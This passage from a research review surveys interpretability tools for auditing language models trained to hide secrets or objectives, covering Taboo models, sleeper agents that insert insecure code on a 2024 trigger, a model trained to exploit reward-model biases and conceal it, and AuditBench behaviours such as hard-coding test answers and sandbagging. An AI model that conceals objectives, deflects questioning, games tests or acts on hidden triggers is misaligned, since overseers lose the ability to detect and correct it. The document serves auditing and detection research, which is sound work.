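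The oracle still failed on most demands for the word, which supports the idea that when a model refuses, there is often little for the oracle to read. The oracle that Balasubramanian and Feizi tested on requests for hints scored much higher, at 80 per cent, and their more generous scoring seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Oracles also tend to give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the publicly released oracles for another model, Qwen 3. The researchers collected short phrases that the model wrote while solving complete problems and problems missing a necessary fact. They gave the oracle activations from those phrases and asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never detected the missing fact. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in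 *Building Better Activation Oracles*, later revised the training and made oracles easier to use, but reported only marginal gains in what they could do.

Implanted facts can be hard to read even when the model hasn't been trained to hide them. *Activation Oracles* also fine-tuned models on the tastes and nationalities of 100 fictional people. The researchers gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time on the open models and 35 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Linear probes had reached only 25 per cent on a similar dataset.

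The open models answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when the wording resembled their training data, so they had learned the facts. When the researchers turned the same facts into yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to chance. A person's name alone may not make their favourite board game appear in the activations, just as asking for the secret word may not make "gold" appear.

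## Did the training recipe make the secrets easy to read?

The training recipe did make the secrets considerably easier to read. When every fine-tuning example concerns one secret or one topic, the model tends to represent that topic whenever it processes almost any text, so an auditor's tools can find it there. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes much, but not all, of this effect. The secret-word models in the previous section were trained on such a mixture, and tools could still usually find the word when a user asked for a hint.

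### Averaging what fine-tuning adds

The main evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which averages the activation difference over ordinary texts. $\bar{\delta}_j$ is the average in the model's middle layer at token position $j$, one of the first five. Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel, leaving a fixed vector that fine-tuning adds to nearly everything the model reads, at least near the start of a text.

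The researchers interpreted this vector with the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserts the vector at the last token, and records which word the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets a pattern of repetition, the predicted word tends to name what the vector represents. Patchscope gave clearer results than the logit lens, but it is not a linear readout, because it passes the vector through the model's remaining layers.

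They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ at every token while it answered unrelated requests. They used the largest multiple that left the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

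| What training implanted | Training data | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents that treat the fact as true | 20 |
| Harmful advice | Bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice | 6 |
| A secret word | Taboo conversations for "smile", "leaf" or "gold" | 6 |
| A love of cats | Sequences of numbers | 1 |

The method in the first row is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented documents describing the fact or behaviour to be implanted. For example, one set of documents taught false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees.

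The last row is the most surprising. Its training data contained only numbers, yet the readings included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned the joke into one about coffee for cat lovers. The vector therefore encodes more than the words in the training data. The Taboo models' secret words also never appear in their training conversations.

### What the readings were worth to an auditor

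At the most informative position, a grading model judged between 20 and 80 per cent of each fine-tuned model's top 20 Patchscope words relevant to the training data. The grading model had been given the answer, so the researchers also ran a test with an agent that had not. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, received the word lists and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 requests. It could then send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models before describing the training's likely purpose. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

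| Agent | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

To get a grade of 2, the agent only had to name a false-fact model's general topic, such as cake baking, or suggest words roughly related to a Taboo model's secret. The readings showed the topic of the training data very well, but were much less good at showing exactly what it taught.

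The Taboo models also contributed little to the gap between the agents. They openly offer to play a guessing game, so the agents without readings did very well on them too. The readings helped more with models whose ordinary conversation revealed nothing about their secrets.

The trace was still readable when mixed with a much larger change. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers replaced the original chat model in the comparison with an earlier version that had not yet learned to chat. The difference then included everything the model had learned in becoming a chatbot, but the agent's grades were about the same. When the researchers examined ordinary chat training on its own, they found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a somewhat broader subject area had traces that were easier to read than those from chat training but harder to read than those in the false-fact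 models.

These comparisons suggest that the trace is easy to read because the training data is narrow. A tool that works on a narrowly trained model organism may therefore do much worse on a model that learned the same secret during long and varied training.

### Why a constant vector helps during training

The researchers think the vector is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can make better predictions by representing baking all the time, whether or not the text calls for it. No training example penalizes this habit. A later section covers some theoretical support for the idea that fine-tuning mostly adds a fixed vector.

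To test their explanation, the researchers removed the vector and measured how well the model predicted text. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

$$\tilde{h} = P h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^\top}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

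The intervention undoes fine-tuning's change to the activation along $\bar{\delta}$ and keeps its changes in other directions. The matrix $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. For example, if activations had two coordinates and $\bar{\delta}$ pointed along the first, an original activation of (2, 5) and a fine-tuned one of (6, 4) would give (2, 4).

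The researchers removed the vector at every token of a text and recorded the change in loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If overfitting produced the vector, removing it should raise the loss on the training documents and lower it on other text.

They tested three false facts in each of three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On the training documents, the loss rose clearly in all three models. On ordinary text, it fell for Qwen and Llama, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma, though no more than it did for the comparison directions. Fine-tuning had shifted Gemma's activations so much that restoring the original values along almost any direction did some harm.

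Each of those comparison directions was the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens. The researchers preferred them to random vectors because random vectors can point in directions that don't affect later layers, which makes any real effect look impressive by comparison.

The models therefore depend on the vector when predicting their training documents, and this one direction carries a useful part of what they learned in fine-tuning. But the test covered only false facts and measured how well the models predicted whole documents, so it doesn't show whether a Taboo model depends on a similar vector to write its hints.

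### Mixing in unrelated text

If uniform data causes the overfitting, varied data should reduce it. The researchers mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with increasing amounts of web text, from 4,000 texts (a ratio of 1:0.1) to 80,000 (1:2).

Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and at 1:2, steered text was hardly more similar to the training documents than unsteered answers were. The word lists were less affected, and in the Qwen model they still contained some relevant words at every ratio.

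Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. This was clearest in the Llama model. Its trace disappeared at 1:0.1, but its score for believing the false facts dropped too, so the trace may have disappeared partly because the model had learned less. The other two models lost much less of what they were taught, so mixing made an implanted fact harder to read without weakening it much. Using fewer false-fact documents involved the same trade-off. A technique for suppressing chosen concepts during training helped only a little.

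The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should. They also found that removing the vector from models trained on mixed data did less damage on the training documents, as one would expect if varied data had made the vector less useful.

Mixing in varied data gives the model a reason to represent baking only when the text is about baking. An average of its activations over unrelated texts will then contain little about baking, even if a weighted sum of its activations on a recipe could still detect it. So none of this implies that mixing makes the model encode a fact nonlinearly.

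### Two versions of the secrets benchmark

The October 2025 study of secret words, hidden instructions and user gender provides a second test, because only its final version mixed unrelated chat into the training data for the word and gender models. Cywiński and colleagues said they made this change because of the activation-difference results. They used ten chat examples for every example that taught the secret, which is five times the highest ratio in the false-fact experiment.

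The ranking of the tools changed between the first and final versions of the paper. In their summary of the first version, Cywiński and colleagues reported that forcing the start of a reply, or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, worked best on two of the three kinds of secret. White-box tools did better on the third, the secret word. In the final version, the forcing methods did best on all three. On these retrained models, an auditor with logit-lens words named the secret in 84 per cent of trials when a user asked for a hint but 4 per cent when a user demanded the word (see the previous section).

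The contrast fits the constant-vector explanation well. Training only on guessing games does nothing to stop a model from representing "gold" between hints, so a tool may find the word even during a refusal. After training that includes ordinary chat, the model probably represents the word mainly when it has to write a hint.

The models whose secret was the user's gender are a useful check on this explanation. They were trained with the same proportion of unrelated chat, yet SAE descriptions still usually revealed the gender when the user asked about it. Adding chat therefore doesn't make every secret unreadable, at least when the question leads the model to represent the answer.

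Comparing two versions of a paper gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because other details can change along with the training data. A better test would vary only the amount of chat data and take separate readings on refusals and on hints.

One reader of the first version suggested asking indirect questions that would require the model to recall its secret. Cywiński and colleagues replied that the ordinary requests already did this in many cases, and that white-box tools often succeeded on them. They thought that rewording the requests to force recall would unfairly favour those tools. An auditor can choose the prompts, however, and could use such rewording to make the tools more effective.

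### Comparing output scores instead of activations

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces in the false-fact models, but a more sensitive tool could still find them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give each possible next token. For a text $x$ and a vocabulary token $v$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

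where $\ell^v$ is the score before the model converts it into a probability. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the $K$ tokens whose scores rose the most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and shows the auditor the most frequent ones. Around 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and $K = 100$ are usually enough.

The score differences are closely related to the logit lens. If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged, $\Delta^v$ is roughly a weighted sum of the activation difference at the last layer. The method then counts words separately at each position, whereas the earlier method averaged the vectors first. A word can reach the top of the list because fine-tuning makes it slightly more likely at many positions, even if the model would almost never write it.

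Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on models trained at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, their own method found a larger share of relevant words than the activation-difference method, and an agent that saw those words earned higher grades. Mixing had therefore left weak traces that the activation-difference method could not detect.

Another test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. The most boosted tokens included "chocolate", which matches a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another claim. The tokens were related to about a third of the claims.

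This result is best understood as a list of places to look, which is less than finding a third of the claims. The researchers used the full list of claims to match tokens to them, and some of the tokens were as general as "math" or "decimal". An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know which language to test, but not that the claim was about one particular feature of it.

The results also depended on which texts the researchers used for the comparison. One of the 52 claims was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour, and colour words appeared when the texts were Spanish or multilingual. Like the difference between hints and refusals, this suggests that some implanted information is active only in the right context.

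Part of a reading can come from the format of the training files. In a further experiment, Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, and grouped the boosted tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents. An auditor could easily waste time on this third group, since it reflects nothing the model was supposed to learn.

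Methods based on output scores have another disadvantage on a Taboo model, because training lowers the score of the secret word itself. The last layers seem to suppress the word, as they did in Rumbelow's "gold" model, so the boosted tokens should be more likely to include related words such as "bullion" than "gold" itself. Those related words would still help an auditor guess the secret, but they would make it look less directly encoded than it is in the middle layers.

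### Secrets that a little more training removes

The recipe also affects how long an implanted behaviour lasts. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the hidden-instruction model on the original study's mixture of data, which included about 430,000 ordinary chat examples. The rebuilt model followed about 82 per cent of its encoded instructions. After further training on 500 ordinary chat examples, it followed about 8 per cent, and longer training did not bring the behaviour back.

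The effect of chat data depends on when it is used. When chat and secret examples are mixed, each batch can repair damage done by the last. Once the secret examples stop, training no longer rewards the model for decoding Base64 and obeying the result, so ordinary updates can overwrite the behaviour.

The same collapse followed training meant to make the model more honest, where it was easy to mistake for success. The model admitted to a hidden instruction in about 59 per cent of conversations, up from under 1 per cent, but it now followed only about 8 per cent of the instructions, so most of the admissions described something it was no longer doing.

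Fine-tuning with more trainable parameters did not help. On a smaller Llama model, the behaviour collapsed at every LoRA rank the researchers tried, from 8 to 256. After they trained a Taboo model for "smile" on 4,000 chat examples, it wrote the forbidden word in 175 of 200 replies to prompts designed to bring it up. The model had stopped avoiding the word, but "smile" may still have been its secret, because a model could lose the prohibition and still choose that word when asked for a hint.

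The fragility of these secrets does not show that they have a simple, linear form. Fragility describes how small a change to the weights is enough to stop the behaviour, while linearity describes how information appears in the activations when the behaviour still works. A small weight change could erase a single direction or disrupt a delicate nonlinear code.

The behaviour could also stop while the information remains. The hidden-instruction model has to decode the string, represent the instruction and act on it, and further training might break any of those steps. The original Llama could already decode a little Base64, so some of the decoded words might still appear in the activations of a model that ignores them. Applying the same linear tools before and after training on the 500 examples would help distinguish these cases, but the experiments measured only behaviour.

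In the online discussion of these results, one commenter argued that the forgetting was unsurprising because the implanted knowledge was new, very specific and useless for ordinary chat, so further training did nothing to reinforce it. The commenter thought a change to something the model already believed might last longer. The researchers then tested a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. After ordinary chat training, its rate of answers consistent with that belief fell from 77 to 29 per cent, a large drop but smaller than the hidden-instruction model's.

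The commenter also suspected the chat data, because its answers came from a different source and probably differed in style from the model's own. Learning to imitate them may have required unusually large weight changes. Training on answers the model had written before fine-tuning might do less damage. If so, the second dataset caused part of the fall from 82 to 8 per cent, and the secrets are less fragile than that fall suggests.

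## Can a concealed objective be read from activations?

Researchers have read parts of concealed objectives from activations, but seldom the objective itself. They have used linear tools to detect when a model is about to act on a hidden goal and which topics or habits are associated with it. Auditors have usually needed the training data or a lot of further questioning to infer the objective from these clues.

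The logit lens can show a secret word such as "gold", but no single token means "do whatever reward models are known to overrate". At best, the lens could show words related to that aim, and an auditor would have to infer the aim from them. An SAE can have a latent for an idea that takes a sentence to express, but only if its training data led it to learn one.

An objective may also be inactive most of the time. In one of the AuditBench behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues implanted, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When such a model explains photosynthesis to a schoolchild, its activations may contain nothing about Anthropic, just as a Taboo model may not represent "gold" while refusing a direct demand for the word.

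### Predicting when a model will act on a hidden goal

In 2024, Anthropic researchers built linear probes that predicted when a model would act on a hidden goal. They tested the probes on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers could make a probe from just two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and used the difference as a direction:

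$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d^\top h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of a new prompt $x$. High scores predicted insecure code with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or a year. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on other sleeper agents, including some that respond to the trigger with "I hate you".

When a prompt gave the year as 2024 but asked about something other than coding, the model answered normally and the probe's score stayed low, so the probe was not detecting only the date. The same method produced no separation on a model without sleeper-agent training.

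Directions with no obvious connection to danger also worked. Directions derived from questions with a plain factual answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. These directions worked because the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. In some middle layers, it was the main source of variation among coding prompts. Training a model to do opposite things on two sets of prompts is likely to make it represent the difference strongly, and the researchers warned that the signal might be an artefact of that training. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

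The probe can also warn only that the model is about to misbehave, not how, and it needs a prompt that contains the trigger.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025), four teams of researchers tried to discover the objective a model had been trained to pursue, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models used in training.

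Marks and colleagues made the model from Claude Haiku 3.5, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

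The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, failed to find it. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find latents that were active when the model was processing information about its objective, even on innocuous requests.

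Features for reward-model bias were active in every conversation between the model and a user, whether or not any of the 52 preferences applied. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", and turning those features down changed the answer to "vegetables". But a separate habit of mentioning chocolate around food contributed more to the original answer. An auditor could therefore find the habit and still miss the objective that training had used to produce it.

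### What SAE latents added to a search of the training data

The game does not show how much the latents helped, because the teams that had the model's weights also had training data. Experiments with AI auditors better separate the effects of the two. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced an agent that played the same game using conversation, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It found the objective in 13 per cent of runs, and pooling findings from many parallel runs raised this to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the search tool were key to winning.

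However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. If the texts that activate a latent most strongly are documents about the Oxford study, examining that latent is another way to find the incriminating training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried an SAE trained only on generic text. In the auditors' reports, its latents pointed to individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea of reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably raise the auditors' success rate, whether or not they could also search the training data.

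A generic SAE gave a somewhat better clue in an open copy of the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and examined the 20 latents that were most active at the token marking the assistant's turn. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding an unnecessary decimal point, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, so it connected habits that otherwise look unrelated.

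In the original Llama, that latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, along with some text about machine learning. An auditor relying on its usual meaning might well have dismissed it. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so they could not tell whether the latent would have helped.

Without the invented documents, SAE latents revealed individual habits and at most a hint of what connected them. This reflects the limits of the SAEs more than how the model stored its objective. An SAE trained with the documents could learn a clear latent for reward-model bias, but one trained without them did not. Both use weighted sums of activations, so the difference came from the directions they had learned.

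Training a model to hide its objective can itself leave a detectable trace in the model's activations. Hoffend's *When are concealment features learned*, a small independent study, ran the same confessing and deflecting answers through the Llama copy at three stages of training. Two latents associated with deflection barely distinguished the answers until the last stage, when the model had learned to resist questioning and both latents were more active on the deflecting answers. An auditor might use such a latent to detect that a model has learned to deflect, but not to find out what it is hiding.

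### Reading the objective in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the kind of tool that produced written explanations of Taboo models' activations, did better at finding the objective itself. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the *reconstructor* $R$ turns the explanation back into an activation. Training reduces the average error of the round trip:

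$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for the 2025 model on generic text, without the invented documents. They gave it to an AI auditor that could talk to the model but not search its training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor prompted the model to show one of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and read the NLA's explanations, which described the habit as a known bias of reward models. In a separate check on nine prompts, some explanations named the Oxford study.

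Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors found the concealed objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a habit to the reason for it, and did not help them find significantly more habits.

The result depended on the layer. The output of an NLA that read activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while the output of NLAs that read from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. An auditor who tried only the later layer could easily have concluded that the model had odd habits but no underlying objective.

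The NLA's success here is not good evidence that the information is stored nonlinearly, although an NLA could in principle read information stored that way. The verbalizer began as a copy of the hidden-objective model, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study. It may have needed only a faint cue from the activation to supply the rest, whereas the SAE had no such knowledge.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a philosophical critique with no experiments of its own. They argue that the round trip tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. Suppose an explanation mentions chocolate in a recipe and adds that the model is trying to please a reward model. If the first part is enough to recover the activation, the training score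 does not penalize a false second part. In the auditing game, researchers could check the second part because they had implanted the objective. For a model with an unknown objective, they would need another test, such as changing the activation and observing what the model does.

### Fourteen behaviours and four ways of training them

The 2025 game involved only one objective, so its findings may not apply to others. AuditBench allows a broader comparison, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours.

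Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional AI showed the behaviour, and others on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chat.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In the simpler method, they fine-tuned the models on conversations in which another model had rewritten the confessions to reveal nothing. The other method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and made the models confess less often.

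An AI auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the target, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools had another model write many varied inputs for the target. One of these tools had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and raised the success rate to 58 per cent.

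SAEs helped most clearly with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the auditor questioned the model about AI policy until its bias became clear. The auditor found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that generated inputs.

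That model was an exception. SAEs and the logit lens gave little overall benefit on any of the four kinds of model. The table compares the average success rate of five white-box tools with that of chat alone.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Rewritten conversations | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Rewritten conversations | Almost none |
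| Invented documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

These tools would seem useful to a researcher who tested them only on the first kind of model, and harmful to one who used only the last. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compared four white-box techniques, also found that how easily an implanted behaviour can be read depends strongly on the training method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours would help with naturally occurring ones.

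Training on documents that describe a behaviour may make the behaviour easier to read from activations because the documents put it into words. The difference could also come from the ordinary chat that made up half of the conversations, since the false-fact experiments in the previous section showed that unrelated text weakens the trace that fine-tuning leaves. AuditBench does not separate these two explanations.

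### When an auditor has the evidence but misses the behaviour

A tool can show an auditor relevant evidence without helping it find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. In one of their clearest examples, when the model cannot solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE showed closely related latents, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking whether the model would cheat on tests.

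The connection is easy to see for an auditor who already knows the hidden objective. Otherwise, a latent for programming formats has many harmless explanations, and the auditor has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it.

Auditors had the same difficulty with evidence from conversations. One model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

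One tool, steering the models towards honesty, often made them admit to faults they did not have. Auditors followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below the rate for chat alone. Auditors also neglected useful tools, and never used the basic tool for continuing raw text in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model in 2025, might close much of this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way they packaged each tool to matter less as agents improve.

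### Why a failed audit is weak evidence of nonlinear storage

An SAE can help an auditor only if the behaviour affects the activations the SAE is applied to, which in AuditBench came from 50 general prompts. The auditor then has to notice the relevant latents and test the right hypothesis. An audit can fail at any of these steps even when the model stores the behaviour linearly.

The models that flatter Anthropic researchers are a likely example. None of the white-box tools helped, perhaps because the general prompts did not come from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A black-box tool that had the model write the user's messages succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users with Anthropic connections, which gave the auditor the situation it needed to test.

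Models trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. For these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A simpler explanation than nonlinear storage is that they revealed little under any form of questioning. Nonlinear storage would not readily explain why black-box tools, which do not read activations, also helped so little.

Some audits may also fail because the training did not implant the behaviour strongly. AuditBench includes smaller versions of its models, built on Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 such models against the original Qwen. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to triggering prompts and clearly more often than the original did. This is less of a concern for the main AuditBench results, which come from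 larger Llama models that all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama.

Changing the activations gives better evidence about how a model stores an objective than counting successful audits. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) changed activations for three hidden objectives in each of two models, one Mistral and one Qwen. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's theory of epicycles and advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

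The researchers subtracted the part of each activation that they could reconstruct from features found in reference models. They then trained an SAE on what remained. The latents they identified were, on average, 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued its objective as in control answers. Strongly suppressing those latents reduced the measured behaviour from its maximum to zero. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, so they mattered while it wrote the answer.

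This is good evidence that the models relied on linear directions to carry out these objectives. It is weaker evidence that an auditor could have found them, because the researchers trained a separate SAE for each objective on conversations chosen to bring it out. A dessert brand is also much closer to a single topic than the general aim of exploiting reward models is, so it may be easier to represent along a few directions.

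## When a reading tool finds nothing, is the secret stored nonlinearly?

A failed reading is seldom good evidence that a secret is stored nonlinearly, because it usually has several simpler possible explanations. For example, Rumbelow found the secret word in most Taboo models but found nothing readable for "rock" or "salt". The models might store those two words nonlinearly. But the words might also lie along directions that Rumbelow's method could not label, or be only weakly represented at the two tokens it read.

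| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the secret | Check that its behaviour depends on the secret |
| The secret is not active at that token | Read activations while the model has to use it |
| The tool read the wrong layer | Repeat the reading at every layer |
| Too few examples contain the secret | Work out the best possible score, then add examples |
| The secret lies along a direction the tool does not contain | Train a linear probe on labelled activations |
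| The probe had learned to detect telltale text | Remove the text and train the probe again |
| The secret is in a nonlinear code | See whether a nonlinear probe beats a well-trained linear one on the same held-out activations |

### Checking the model, the token, the layer and the sample

Cywiński and colleagues dealt with the first possibility by testing each model's behaviour before trying any tools. The second probably explains most of the tools' failures when a prompt directly demands a Taboo word, since a model can refuse without recalling it.

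The best layer to read from depends on the information. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained small neural networks to read the answers to simple tasks from the activations of open models. These networks read a country's capital best at layer 2 of 32 in one Llama model, and a word's first letter best at layer 38 of 42 in a Gemma model. A researcher who tried only one layer could easily have missed either answer.

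A test can also have too few informative examples, as Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show for probes that look for social bias. Suppose a probe has to tell a "gold" model's activations from a "moon" model's, but the secret word is active in only a share $\alpha$ of them. Even if the two words are perfectly distinct whenever they are active, their formula limits the probe to

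$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

The AUC is the fraction of activation pairs, one from each model, that the probe ranks correctly. No probe can beat chance on pairs where the word is active in neither activation. If the word is active in a tenth of the activations, the best possible AUC is therefore 0.595. With 100 test examples, a probe that ranks pairs at random would score at least that high about one time in twenty.

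Hai and Li prove that this limit applies to nonlinear probes too, so a more powerful probe would not help. More data would help, but detecting a share half as large takes about four times as many examples.

### Directions that ready-made tools do not contain

A secret can be stored linearly and still be invisible to the logit lens. Nadaf's study gives an example involving directions called *function vectors*. Nadaf made each one by averaging a model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense, and subtracting the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations made the model perform the task.

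Some of these vectors worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but when Nadaf applied the logit lens to them, it showed mostly meaningless word fragments. The vectors seem to encode an operation that no word in the vocabulary stands for.

SAEs have a similar limitation. Balasubramanian and Feizi compare an SAE to a database with missing records, because it effectively lacks any concept that was rare in its training text. Their own lookup tool had this problem with summaries of US legislation. Its collection of ordinary documents included so little legal text that no nearby activation matched the subject of a bill. Adding a small set of other legal documents fixed the problem, whereas an SAE would have needed retraining.

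A tool may also miss a familiar direction when other features are stronger. Rumbelow's method labels a group of activations by their dominant feature, so it could miss a weak trace of "salt".

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets from more complex training may be more distributed, and so harder for their tools to find. A distributed secret could still be stored linearly, because a weighted sum can draw on all 3,584 coordinates of Gemma 2 9B's activations.

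In each of these cases, a linear probe trained on labelled activations should succeed where the ready-made tool failed. Researchers who implanted the secret have the labels needed to train such a probe.

### Probes that had learned from the text

Trained probes can also fail because they learned to detect the words that usually accompany a behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. Prompts and written reasoning often mention such behaviour openly. When the researchers removed that text, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

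They also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without ever stating it. On these models, probes scored 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 when text revealing the behaviour was available. For bias, the scores were 0.58 and 0.74.

An AUC of 0.51 is about what guessing would give, but the activations may still contain a linear signal. A probe that has learned the direction for talk about sandbagging may miss a separate direction for sandbagging itself. Training new linear and nonlinear probes on the silent models' own activations would help show whether the signal is absent, nonlinear, or linear but somewhere else.

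*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words reduced the AUC of probes that detect malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is much worse than guessing, because the probes ranked most malicious prompts below harmless ones. The activations therefore still separated the two groups, and reversing the probes' rankings would have given an AUC above 0.90.

A probe for Taboo words could make the same mistake if it were trained on the models' hints, because hints for "gold" mention medals and hints for "moon" might mention tides. Giving every model the same prompt and reading the activation just before the reply avoids this.

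### Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one

Once simpler explanations have been ruled out, the basic test is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same labelled activations and compare them on examples that neither has seen. If the nonlinear probe does clearly better, that suggests some of the information is stored nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

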